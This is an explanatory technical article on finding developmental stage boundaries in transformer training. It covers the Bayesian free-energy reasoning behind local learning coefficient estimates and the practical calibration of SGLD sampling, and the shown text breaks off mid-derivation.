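# Locating developmental stage boundaries from training checkpoints

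## What a stage boundary is, and the two models used as examples

A neural network acquires its abilities gradually during training. A developmental stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change dominates. A stage boundary is the training step, or range of steps, at which one stage ends and the next begins. Researchers locate boundaries afterward by measuring how the network changed from one saved copy to the next. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute it. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example, dividing the training of two small networks into five stages each. A reworked version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed in 2025.

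### Training, checkpoints and transformers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random parameters. Each step runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures its error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a model that gives "sugar" a high probability has a low loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss curve plots the average loss over many tokens against the training step.

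A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one training step. Anyone who has the checkpoints can run old versions of the model and measure things that nobody thought to measure during training.

Both example networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in its input, and each layer adds its output to those lists. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. Most transformers also have multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately.

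In-context learning is the ability to do better on a task by using information in the input while the parameters stay fixed. After "A B C A B", a model with this ability predicts C, even if that sequence never appeared in training. The usual score for language models is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

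Researchers can describe a checkpoint by its parameters or by what it computes. To describe what it computes, they run every checkpoint on the same fixed inputs and join each checkpoint's outputs into one vector. With *n* inputs and *m* output numbers per input, each checkpoint becomes a point with *mn* coordinates. The space of these points is called function space, and training traces a path through it. A transformer adds up the outputs of the heads in a layer, so swapping the weights of two heads in that layer changes the parameters but not the outputs. A boundary in parameter space may therefore have no counterpart in function space.

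### Why researchers look for boundaries

A training run can leave thousands of checkpoints, too many to examine closely, and stage boundaries help researchers choose among them. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same language model as Hoogland and colleagues. They mapped how it treats different kinds of tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, which they gave as the ends of four of its stages. Hoogland and colleagues put the middle two at 8,500 and 17,000. Since the two teams overlap and the model is the same, this difference suggests that the boundaries are meant to be precise only to within about 500 steps.

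"Stage" can also mean a phase of the training recipe, which is unrelated to a developmental stage. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), for example, sampled 30 of the 267 checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI published for one of its models, half from "stage 1" (pretraining) and half from "stage 2" (mid-training). The developers planned these phases, unlike developmental stages, so they know where each one ends.

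Boundaries also help researchers find the mechanism behind an ability, because the components that changed when the ability appeared are candidates. Trott describes a study of words with several senses, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to tell the senses apart near step 1,000. At the same time, two of the four heads in the third layer of one small model began attending to the word that distinguishes the senses, such as "marinated". Disabling the candidate heads impaired performance later in training but made no difference early on, when the ability had not yet appeared. The timing narrowed the search, but the disabling experiment was needed to show that the heads mattered. The effect was weaker in larger models because other heads did overlapping work.

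The loss curve alone is a poor guide to stage boundaries because it is an average, which can fall smoothly while its parts change at different times. Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors, who compared models of about 124 million parameters with simple tables of word frequencies. The models came closest to the frequencies of single tokens around step 1,000, then to those of pairs, triples and longer runs, in that order. The loss curve cannot show this sequence because it gives only one number per step. Barez and colleagues make a related point about in-context learning, whose score can change abruptly in a narrow window while the loss curve has only a small bump. They add that most transitions are too small to produce even a bump. They also raise the safety concern that, if an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint give limited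 assurance about the final model.

The language of stages comes from embryology. No two cells are exactly alike, yet cells of one type pass through the same recognizable stages. In 1957 the biologist C. H. Waddington pictured this as a landscape in which a cell starts at the top, able to become many things, and reaches its final form at the bottom. The mathematician René Thom later connected the landmarks on the way down with singularities, points where the geometry changes in kind. Hoogland and colleagues asked whether neural networks have a similar landscape. If they do, networks with the same architecture and data but different seeds (the random settings that fix the starting parameters and the order of the data) should go through the same stages. Two studies offer some support. Wang and colleagues found a similar overall organization in four seeds, although the same functions appeared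 in different heads. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training text altered how long models spent in each phase but not the phases themselves. Still, a handful of seeds is weak evidence compared with what embryologists have, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their stages are universal.

### Three meanings of "boundary"

Researchers use "stage boundary" for different events. It can mean a jump, where the model's state changes a lot within a few training steps, or a bend, where the rate or direction of change alters, as when a slowly rising score starts to rise quickly. It can also mean a pause between two periods of change. Hoogland and colleagues look for pauses in an estimate of the model's complexity.

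An invented score *s* that rises twice during 12,000 steps shows how far apart these can fall:

*s*(*t*) = 10 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 3,000)/500)) + 10 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 9,000)/500))

```
 20 |                                        *********
    |                                      **
 15 |                                   ***
    |                                 **
 10 |                *****************
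    |              **
  5 |           ***
    |         **
  0 |*********
    +-------------------------------------------------
              B  J           P
     0           3,000       6,000       9,000       12,000
                        training step
```

The first climb is steepest at step 3,000 (J), which is the closest this curve comes to a jump. The bend is at about step 2,340 (B), where the slope increases fastest. Between the climbs, the curve is flattest at step 6,000 (P), but the slope there is still about a fiftieth of its maximum, so someone has to decide whether that is flat enough to count as a plateau.

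J and P differ in more than the number. If jumps are boundaries, steps 3,000 to 9,000 form one stage, and the score hardly changes for most of it. If pauses are boundaries, those steps are split between two stages at the point where the score is changing least. The first definition treats a stage as a condition the model is in, and the second treats it as a process the model goes through. Both are reasonable, but a researcher who compares boundaries from two papers needs to know which definition each paper used. Bends and pauses do coincide in one case, at a peak or a trough, where the curve changes direction and its slope passes through zero.

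Real measurements diverge in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared several earlier measures of the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that supports in-context learning. The model's in-context learning score and the attention scores of two of these heads changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000. A measure of how strongly the heads feed into one another had been rising gradually since about step 2,000, and its slope changed near the boundary at step 8,500.

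### Gradual stages and logarithmic time

Only a jump implies suddenness, and even a jump in behavior can come from gradual internal change. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed slowly and their contributions added up to a sharp overall transition. They also describe grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early on, but starts getting new ones right only much later and rather quickly. In networks that learned modular arithmetic, internal measurements showed that the general solution grew steadily throughout this delay. The choice of score can also make a change look sudden, because the share of exactly correct answers may jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

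Stages can also overlap. In their language model, Hoogland and colleagues found that certain heads began to feed into one another before the outputs or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of the circuit those heads would form. We can therefore define a stage as little more than a period in which one kind of change dominates. When one process gives way slowly to another, the choice of a single step as the boundary is partly a convention.

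Papers usually plot training on a logarithmic axis because most things change quickly at first and ever more slowly later. Such an axis gives steps 1,000 to 10,000 the same width as steps 10,000 to 100,000. In Pythia, a family of open language models, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* describes an early learning phase over roughly the first of those ranges and a phase with most of the benchmark gains over the second. Checkpoints are often spaced in a similar way. For Pythia, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, then at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and every 10,000 steps after that.

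A logarithmic axis makes early stage boundaries easier to see but compresses later training. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the first boundary is at step 900 of 50,000. That is within the first 2 percent of a linear axis, but slightly past the middle of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 10. The second half of the run takes up only about 8 percent of the logarithmic axis.

The choice also affects calculations. Hoogland and colleagues measure slopes against the logarithm of the step, which multiplies the ordinary slope by the step number. A point where the slope is exactly zero stays at the same step, but other landmarks move. In the invented curve, the steepest point of the first climb moves from step 3,000 to about 3,160, and the flattest point between the climbs moves from 6,000 to about 5,960.

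### The two example models

Hoogland and colleagues chose two settings in which transformers develop in-context learning, because its emergence is the most noticeable structural change known in transformer training.

The language model, with stages LM1 to LM5, predicts text from a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of writing. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Of its 3,355,016 parameters, 2,560,000 only convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token predictions. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, cut down from GPT-2's roughly 50,000, so a model that gave every token an equal chance would have a loss of about 8.5. The team suspects that this small vocabulary made the pause at the end of LM1 more prominent, because it makes individual pairs of tokens more frequent. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, about 5 billion tokens in a single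 pass through the data. The learning rate, which scales each update to the parameters, stayed constant. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in all, and used every tenth one for most of the analysis.

The regression model, with stages LR1 to LR5, is far smaller, at 51,717 parameters. It has two layers with four heads each, and it does have MLPs. Each of its input sequences poses a fresh problem. The program draws a hidden vector **t** of four random numbers, then a series of inputs **x**, also of four random numbers each, and computes for every input

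*y* = **t** · **x** + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.125. The model has to predict each *y* from its **x** and the pairs that came before, up to a total of eight inputs, and its loss is the squared error. Since **t** changes with every sequence, memorizing answers is useless and the model can only succeed by working out **t** from the context. The setting is artificial, but it has the advantage that the right answers are available in advance. A model that ignores the context can do no better than to guess zero every time, for an expected error of 4.125. One that somehow knew **t** exactly would still be left with the noise, 0.125.

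The team trained this model for 500,000 steps of 256 new sequences each, and repeated the run with five seeds. The learning rate rose until the halfway point and then fell, so a change in the second half of the run could be partly due to the schedule. For the complexity estimates, they saved only 190 checkpoints, 100 evenly spaced and 90 logarithmically spaced. The evenly spaced ones are about 5,000 steps apart, so late in training there are far fewer measurements for locating a boundary in the regression model than in the language model.

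## The theory behind reading a pause in complexity as a boundary

Hoogland and colleagues look for pauses in the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian inference in models with redundant parameters. As data accumulates, inference in these models can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one. Whether gradient training does something similar is a separate question, and it is the source of most doubts about the method.

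### The local learning coefficient

Suppose that the parameters *w*₀ are at a local minimum of the loss, so that no small change lowers it. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher, and call the volume they fill *V*(ε). Lowering ε shrinks this volume, and the LLC, written λ, is the rate at which it shrinks:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases *m* is 1 and the last factor disappears. Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value then cuts the volume to a hundredth if λ is 1, but only to a tenth if λ is 1/2. A low LLC therefore indicates degeneracy, meaning that many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

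With one parameter the exponent is easy to work out. If the loss is *w*², the settings with *w*² ≤ ε run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss can take any nearby value however small ε is, so it contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. Hoogland and colleagues give these examples:

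| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² | 3/2 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂², with *w*₃ unused | 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | 1 |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| *w*₁² · *w*₂⁴ | 1/4 |

The last loss is a product that is zero along both axes, so the exponents 1/2 and 1/4 do not add, and the LLC is the smaller one, 1/4.

A model whose loss rises quadratically in all *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2, so we can think of the LLC as half an effective number of parameters. The LLC does not depend on how steep the minimum is. The losses *w*² and 5*w*² have the same LLC because the steeper bowl is narrower but shrinks at the same rate as the loss threshold falls. Measures based on second derivatives miss some degeneracy. At the minimum, all the second derivatives of *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ and of *w*₁² · *w*₂⁴ are zero, but the first loss has twice the LLC of the second. Nobody can calculate the LLC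 of a real transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameter settings near a checkpoint.

### How the Bayesian posterior switches between solutions

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of training a single network. It starts with a distribution called the prior and revises it as examples arrive. After *n* examples, the probability of a setting *w* is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−*nL*(*w*)), where *L* is the average loss on those examples. The revised distribution is called the posterior.

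To compare two solutions, we add up this quantity over the neighborhood of each. The negative logarithm of the total is the free energy *F*, so a lower free energy means more posterior probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) expresses the free energy as the expected total training loss plus a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A solution can have a high free energy because it fits badly or because it works only for a very narrow range of parameters.

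The LLC enters through the size of that range. A setting whose loss is ε above the minimum is less probable by a factor of e^(−*n*ε), so only settings within about 1/*n* of the minimum count for much. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is roughly (1/*n*)^λ. The total for the neighborhood is then about e^(−*nL*) · *n*^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

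*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The full result also has a term of order log log *n* and a constant that depends on the prior.

If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher than a simple one, it gains 0.01*n* from its better fit and loses 10 log *n* from its complexity. The balance changes with *n* as follows, where log is the natural logarithm and smaller terms are omitted.

| Examples (*n*) | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher LLC | Posterior odds |
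|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 69.1 | about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | about 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

The switch comes near *n* = 9,100. It is abrupt even though the data arrives at a steady rate, because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. A quarter more data turns overwhelming odds in one direction into overwhelming odds in the other. If the loss gap were only 0.001, the switch would come near *n* = 116,700. Changes that lower the loss a lot for little added complexity therefore tend to come first.

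If we plot the LLC of the most probable solution against *n*, we get a staircase. Each flat stretch is a solution, and each step is a switch from one solution to the next. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually and settle only briefly near each solution, so the flat stretches shrink to short pauses between long climbs. They use those pauses as stage boundaries. This reverses the theory's division, in which the flat stretches are the phases and the jumps separate them.

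### Transitions that lower the LLC

In the staircase picture, the LLC only rises, but during training it sometimes falls. In the language model the estimate fell by 1.57 during LM3, and in the regression model it fell by 12.3 during LR3 and 44.1 during LR4.

The free energy formula accounts for part of this. If two solutions have the same loss and one has an LLC lower by 10, its free energy is lower by 10 log *n*. According to *Patterning* (2026), the LLC determines which of several equally accurate solutions the posterior favors. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes growing empirical support for the idea that gradient training also moves to more degenerate solutions at similar loss, and links these moves to better performance on new data. Grokking may be an example.

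The formula does not explain the delay, however. The simpler solution has an advantage of 10 log *n* at every sample size above 1, so there is no critical *n* at which the posterior switches, and it would have been on the simpler solution all along. The delay is even harder to explain in the three stages from Hoogland and colleagues, because the loss also fell, by 0.18 in LM3, 0.07 in LR3 and 0.05 in LR4. Both main terms then favor the later solution regardless of *n*, and only the smaller terms, such as the effect of the prior, could have kept the posterior on the earlier one. The more natural explanation is that gradient descent reached the complex solution first because it was easier to reach, but the formula does not include the path that training takes. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

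### Small autoencoders and later tests

The link to gradient training goes back to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which studies an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The network must compress six inputs, only one active at a time, into two numbers. Its 18 parameters are six biases and the two coordinates of an arrow in the plane for each input. At many critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the arrows form a regular polygon.

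The team could calculate the LLC exactly for some of these polygons. The pentagon represents five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLCs differ by 1.5 because the pentagon's unused input leaves three parameters free, two for its arrow and one for its bias. The hexagon fixes all three, and each fixed parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC.

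Chen and colleagues used these numbers and an estimate of the prior's effect to predict that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at *n* = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. The agreement is impressive because the formula holds strictly only for large *n*. It depends on the constant term, since the loss and LLC alone would put the switch near 445.

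They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of data. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the polygons and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. Chen and colleagues proposed that every such transition in gradient training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed. The Bayesian counterparts of those two would occur at such small *n* that modest errors in the LLC or the constants could change the answer.

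These experiments are good evidence that SGD and the Bayesian posterior visit the same solutions, but much weaker evidence that they move between them for the same reason. The training set had 1,000 examples throughout each SGD run, so *n*, which drives the Bayesian switch, never changed. The posterior at *n* = 1,000 was mostly on the hexagon, yet no SGD run went from pentagon to hexagon. Chen and colleagues note that the two kinds of transition need not be related, because a posterior can shift its weight between distant regions that gradient descent cannot easily move between. They also started one set of runs near a four-cornered solution to make transitions easier to see, and the other set from posterior samples, so the experiments do not show how common the sequence is when training starts from ordinary random weights.

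The free energy formula also predicts that, if the constant terms stay the same, each successive Bayesian switch should lower the loss by less per unit of LLC than the one before. The changes Hoogland and colleagues report allow a rough check. In the language model, the loss fell by 0.088 per unit of LLC in LM1, 0.054 in LM2 and 0.046 in LM4, which fits the prediction. It fell by 0.19 in LM5, which does not fit, although the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training. In the regression model, the figure is about 0.015 in both LR1 and LR2. These comparisons are weak evidence because nobody has shown that these stages run from one solution to another in the sense of the theory.

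Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test on transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their task was like the regression model's, except that the hidden vectors came from a fixed set of *M* vectors, so memorizing them could help. A model can ignore the fixed set and use ridge regression, a standard method that also works on new vectors, or it can learn the set and get a lower loss on the training distribution. The team trained models of 2.65 million parameters with *M* from 1 to 32,768, and also with unlimited vectors. At intermediate values of *M*, the models first came close to ridge regression and then moved toward memorization.

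Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and they report LLC estimates in support. The effect of *M* is consistent with this explanation. As *M* grows, ridge regression gets closer to the best possible predictor, so memorization reduces the loss by less, and that reduction should take longer to outweigh the added complexity. However, they take the tradeoff from Bayesian theory without deriving it for gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the link to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It associates transitions with rapid drops in regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and rapid rises in the LLC, but still describes the connection between the Bayesian theory and stages in SGD training as conjectural.

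### Networks whose stages can be calculated

In a few simple networks, researchers can derive the stages of gradient training without the Bayesian analogy. The oldest examples are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Chen and colleagues cite results showing that these networks learn the independent directions of a task separately, strongest first.

The smallest version shows where the plateaus come from. Suppose that a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and must learn to multiply its input by *s*. Its loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)². If the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, their product *u* = *ab* follows

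d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

While *u* is tiny, it grows exponentially but is too small to affect the loss. It then rises quickly and levels off at *s*. If a network learns two such multipliers side by side, with targets 2 and 1 and both starting from *u* = 0.000001, the first is halfway to its target at *t* = 3.6 and the second at *t* = 6.9. The loss plateaus between about *t* = 4.2 and *t* = 5.8. If both start from 0.1 instead, they reach halfway at 0.7 and 1.1, the two rises overlap, and the plateau disappears. The loss function and its critical points are the same in both cases, so there may be a separate solution to pass even when training shows no pause.

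*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to attention without softmax, its usual normalizing step, trained on in-context regression. An attention head computes its weights from two matrices, query and key, which theorists often merge into one. With the merged matrix, training has two sets of fixed points: an unstable one at zero and a stable one at the lowest loss. The loss has one plateau and one sudden drop. With separate matrices of the simplest kind and *D* input coordinates, there are 2^*D* fixed points in function space, one for each subset of input directions that the model may have learned.

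For *D* = 4 there are 16 fixed points, but runs from small weights passed near only five of them. The loss fell in four steps, and its value on each plateau matched the theory. A model stopped after *m* drops approximately performs regression with only the *m* directions in which the inputs vary most. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that the directions are learned in this order because the part of a key vector along a given direction grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its own size times the square of the input variance in that direction. With the experiment's variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, parts that began at equal sizes and did not interfere with each other would start growing rapidly at times in the ratio 1 : 1.8 : 4 : 16.

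With enough heads, the merged and separate versions can compute the same functions, but they go through different numbers of stages on the same task. The number of stages therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged. Zhang and colleagues also saw the single drop and the multiple drops when they put softmax back.

Plateaus can also arise because some parts of a network start learning later than others. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes how attention trains from small initial weights of size ε. In the first stage, which lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε), the weights outside the query and key matrices grow into a simple pattern. The query and key matrices stay small because, at the starting point, changing them has no first-order effect on the loss.

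The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues is only loosely related to these cases. Linear attention with small weights predicts values close to zero from the start, whereas the regression model had to learn to do so during LR1. Its inputs also vary equally in all four directions, so differences in variance cannot explain why it would learn one direction before another. In both deep linear networks and linear attention, complexity only increases, so these cases also leave LR3 and LR4 unexplained.

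### The gap between the theory and real training

The exact models can produce stages without any posterior, so it is unclear how much the Bayesian formula adds. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculated a free energy for one linear attention head that predicts its long-run errors well, but they had to solve the network's dynamics to follow it during training. This difference matters because a stage boundary is a claim about the path of training.

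*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies one reason why Bayesian theory and ordinary training can disagree. Sampling from a posterior is equivalent to training with random noise added to each step, and given enough time, the noise lets the network leave any local minimum. Without the noise, the network can stay there forever. The paper's Bayesian theory agrees with ordinary training, but only because the researchers filtered out runs stuck at poor minima. Developmental stages have to describe whatever run a researcher has, including one that got stuck.

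The mathematics also assumes that the loss function is analytic, which roughly means it has no kinks. Networks with kinked activation functions would need a separate theory, according to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. The autoencoder of Chen and colleagues has this problem at its four-cornered solutions, which account for most of its SGD transitions. The language model probably avoids the problem because it has no MLPs.

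A more serious problem for the LLC curve is that the LLC is defined at local minima, and most checkpoints are not at one. The plateaus of the exactly solvable models are also mostly at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. A sampler that favors nearby low-loss settings should move away from such a point. Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates stayed stable when they held the sampler close to the checkpoint, but they acknowledge that this is surprising and that they have no theory for it. The stability is useful in practice, but it does not establish what the estimates measure.

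They tentatively reply that the estimate may be the LLC of some other function, for which the checkpoint is at a critical point. This could happen if parts of the model have reached critical points for parts of the data while the rest is still learning. The two-multiplier network shows that the idea is coherent. When the first multiplier has settled at 2 and the second is still growing, the first pair of weights is at a minimum of its own part of the loss, although the whole network is not at a minimum. In a language model, the weights that handle common pairs of tokens might settle in the same way before the induction circuit forms. Researchers have since begun to estimate the LLC for separate components and for chosen kinds of data, which could test the idea. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a related approach and treats the neighborhood of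 each parameter setting along the training path as a separate Bayesian model. This makes the neighborhood easier to study, but it does not explain why training moves on to the next one.

If the reply is right, it creates a new difficulty for reading pauses as boundaries. When the parts of a model are independent, their LLCs add, so the total can stop changing because one part is becoming more complex as fast as another is becoming simpler, even though neither has settled. The risk is greatest at peaks and troughs, where the slope has to pass through zero anyway. Four of the eight boundaries in the two example models are peaks or troughs: the ends of LM2, LM3, LR2 and LR4.

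## Finding boundaries in the local learning coefficient curve

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC at each checkpoint by sampling nearby parameters, then smooth the estimates into a curve and mark the training steps where it is flat. The marking is simple and needs no human judgment once someone has chosen its settings. The sampling takes nearly all the compute and introduces most of the uncertainty.

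### Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint

The estimator, which Edmund Lau and co-authors introduced, perturbs the parameters at random around the checkpoint and records how much the loss rises. If many directions are degenerate, the parameters can move a long way at little cost and the estimate is low. The formula is

λ̂ = *nβ* · (E[*L*(*w*)] − *L*(*w*₀))

Here *w*₀ is the checkpoint's parameters, *L*(*w*₀) is their loss, and E[*L*(*w*)] is the average loss of the sampled parameter settings *w*. *n* is the number of examples, and the inverse temperature β controls the weight on the loss. Because *n* and β appear only as a product, *nβ* acts as an effective number of examples, so setting β to 2 is like counting every example twice.

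The sampler draws each setting *w* with a probability proportional to

exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − (γ/2) · ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²)

The first term favors low loss, as in the Bayesian posterior. The second favors settings close to the checkpoint, and the localization strength γ controls how close.

A one-parameter example shows why multiplying the average excess loss by *nβ* gives the LLC. If the loss is *w*² and we ignore localization, the sampled values follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*nβ*). Their average loss is also 1/(2*nβ*), and multiplying it by *nβ* gives 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the average loss is 1/(4*nβ*) and the result is 1/4. Both results agree with the volume definition. In general, the total posterior weight of a neighborhood shrinks like (*nβ*)^(−λ), and differentiating its logarithm gives an average excess loss of about λ/(*nβ*).

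To draw the samples, the team uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

*w* → *w* − (ε/2) · (*nβ* ∇*L*(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*₀)) + noise

where ∇*L* is the gradient on a small batch, ε is the step size, and the noise has variance ε in every parameter. This is an ordinary training step with a pull toward the checkpoint and a random kick added. (The published equation lacks the minus sign and has half the pull. Anyone who implemented it as printed would send the chain uphill.) The team runs several independent chains and averages the loss over all their steps, reusing the batch losses from the gradient calculation to save time.

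They also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every checkpoint gets the same batches and noise. In their comparison, this made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Reusing the seed also makes smoothness weaker evidence of accuracy, because an unlucky draw can shift neighboring estimates together rather than scattering them.

### Settings, cost and calibration

The two example models needed different settings:

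| Setting | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, first 1,000 discarded |
| Step size (ε) | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Localization strength (γ) | 100 | 13.3 |
| Effective number of examples (*nβ*) | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |
| Cost of one LLC curve | about 200 GPU hours | up to 72 CPU hours |

Training the language model took only about 6 GPU hours, while computing the curve took more than 30 times as many. This is because an SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step, and each checkpoint needs 20 × 200 = 4,000 SGLD steps. With a checkpoint every 100 training steps, the curve needs 2 million SGLD steps, 40 times the number of steps in the training run. For additional runs, the team used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. They expect larger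 models to need the same number of samples (between 100 and 10,000). If that is right, the compute needed for a curve, relative to training, depends mainly on the number of checkpoints.

Calibration means balancing three settings. The step size has to be large enough for the estimate to settle before the chain ends, but small enough to keep the chain stable. Localization should be as weak as possible without letting the chain move to a better solution. Hoogland and colleagues recommend making β as large as possible, up to 1/log *n*, the fixed value Lau and co-authors used.

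Their own values of *nβ* were far from that limit, which would be about 75,600 for the 1,048,576 sequences in the regression model's sampling data. Such a large value requires a step size so small that the gradient overwhelms the noise, and the chain then needs bigger batches and many more steps to explore. The team instead replaced *n* with the batch size *m*, giving *m*/log *m*. This formula gives 21.7, the value used for the language model. It would give 148 for the regression model, but the team used 66.7.

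*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes the tradeoff in choosing *nβ*. A larger *nβ* keeps the sampling more local and reduces the bias, but the chain moves less and the estimate becomes noisier. If *nβ* is too small, the chain may cross into another basin, and the estimate is no longer local. The bias is proportional to 1/log(*nβ*), so it is about 2.7 times as large at *nβ* = 66.7 as at *nβ* = 75,600.

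To choose the settings, Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of values and inspected the LLC traces, which plot the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. A healthy trace levels off before the chain ends. They warn of three failures:

- **Divergence:** the gradient term is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate explodes.
- **Non-convergence:** the step size is too small, and the estimate is still changing when the chain stops.
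- **Negative estimates:** localization is too weak, and the chain escapes to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The average sampled loss then falls below *L*(*w*₀), so the formula gives a negative number.

A true LLC is never negative, so a complete escape is easy to spot, but a partial one is not. If 19 of 20 chains give an estimate of 100 and the last finds a slightly better region and gives 50, the average drops to 97.5. That looks normal, but the drop of 2.5 is larger than the entire fall in the language model's LLC during LM3. This is a good reason to plot the chains individually, as the team recommends. They also checked their settings on earlier checkpoints, since settings that work at the end of training can cause divergence earlier.

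Other choices mattered less. In the regression model, the size of the sampling dataset had little effect beyond a certain point, and the batch size had almost none. Replacing the training loss with one that fits the theory's assumptions did not change the order of the tested checkpoints. It also barely changed the estimates, except at the final checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher value.

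Later work has made the sampler easier to use, but it still needs calibration. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared plain SGLD with a version that uses RMSProp to adapt the step size for each parameter. It estimated LLCs for individual attention heads across training at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The adaptive version gave more consistent curves over this range, with fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was far too large, the adaptive version returned no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also uses an adaptive sampler. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step sizes for five experiments range from 0.003 down to 0.00001, a factor of 300, so settings from one experiment are only a starting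 point for the next.

### How local the estimate is

The LLC is a property of a vanishingly small neighborhood, but the sampler explores a large one. By the estimator's formula, the sampled networks' loss is higher than the checkpoint's by an average of λ̂/(*nβ*). Hoogland and colleagues plot values around 100 for the language model, which at *nβ* = 21.7 means a rise of about 4.6. All of training lowered the model's loss by only 4.47, so the typical network sampled at a late checkpoint has lost about everything the model had learned. The estimate may still be a useful signal, but it is not a measurement made right next to the checkpoint.

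Localization introduces a second distortion. Suppose that the loss rises as *cw*² along one direction. The true LLC counts 1/2 for this direction however steep it is. Once we include the pull toward the checkpoint, the sampler's long-run average is instead

½ · *c* / (*c* + γ/(2*nβ*))

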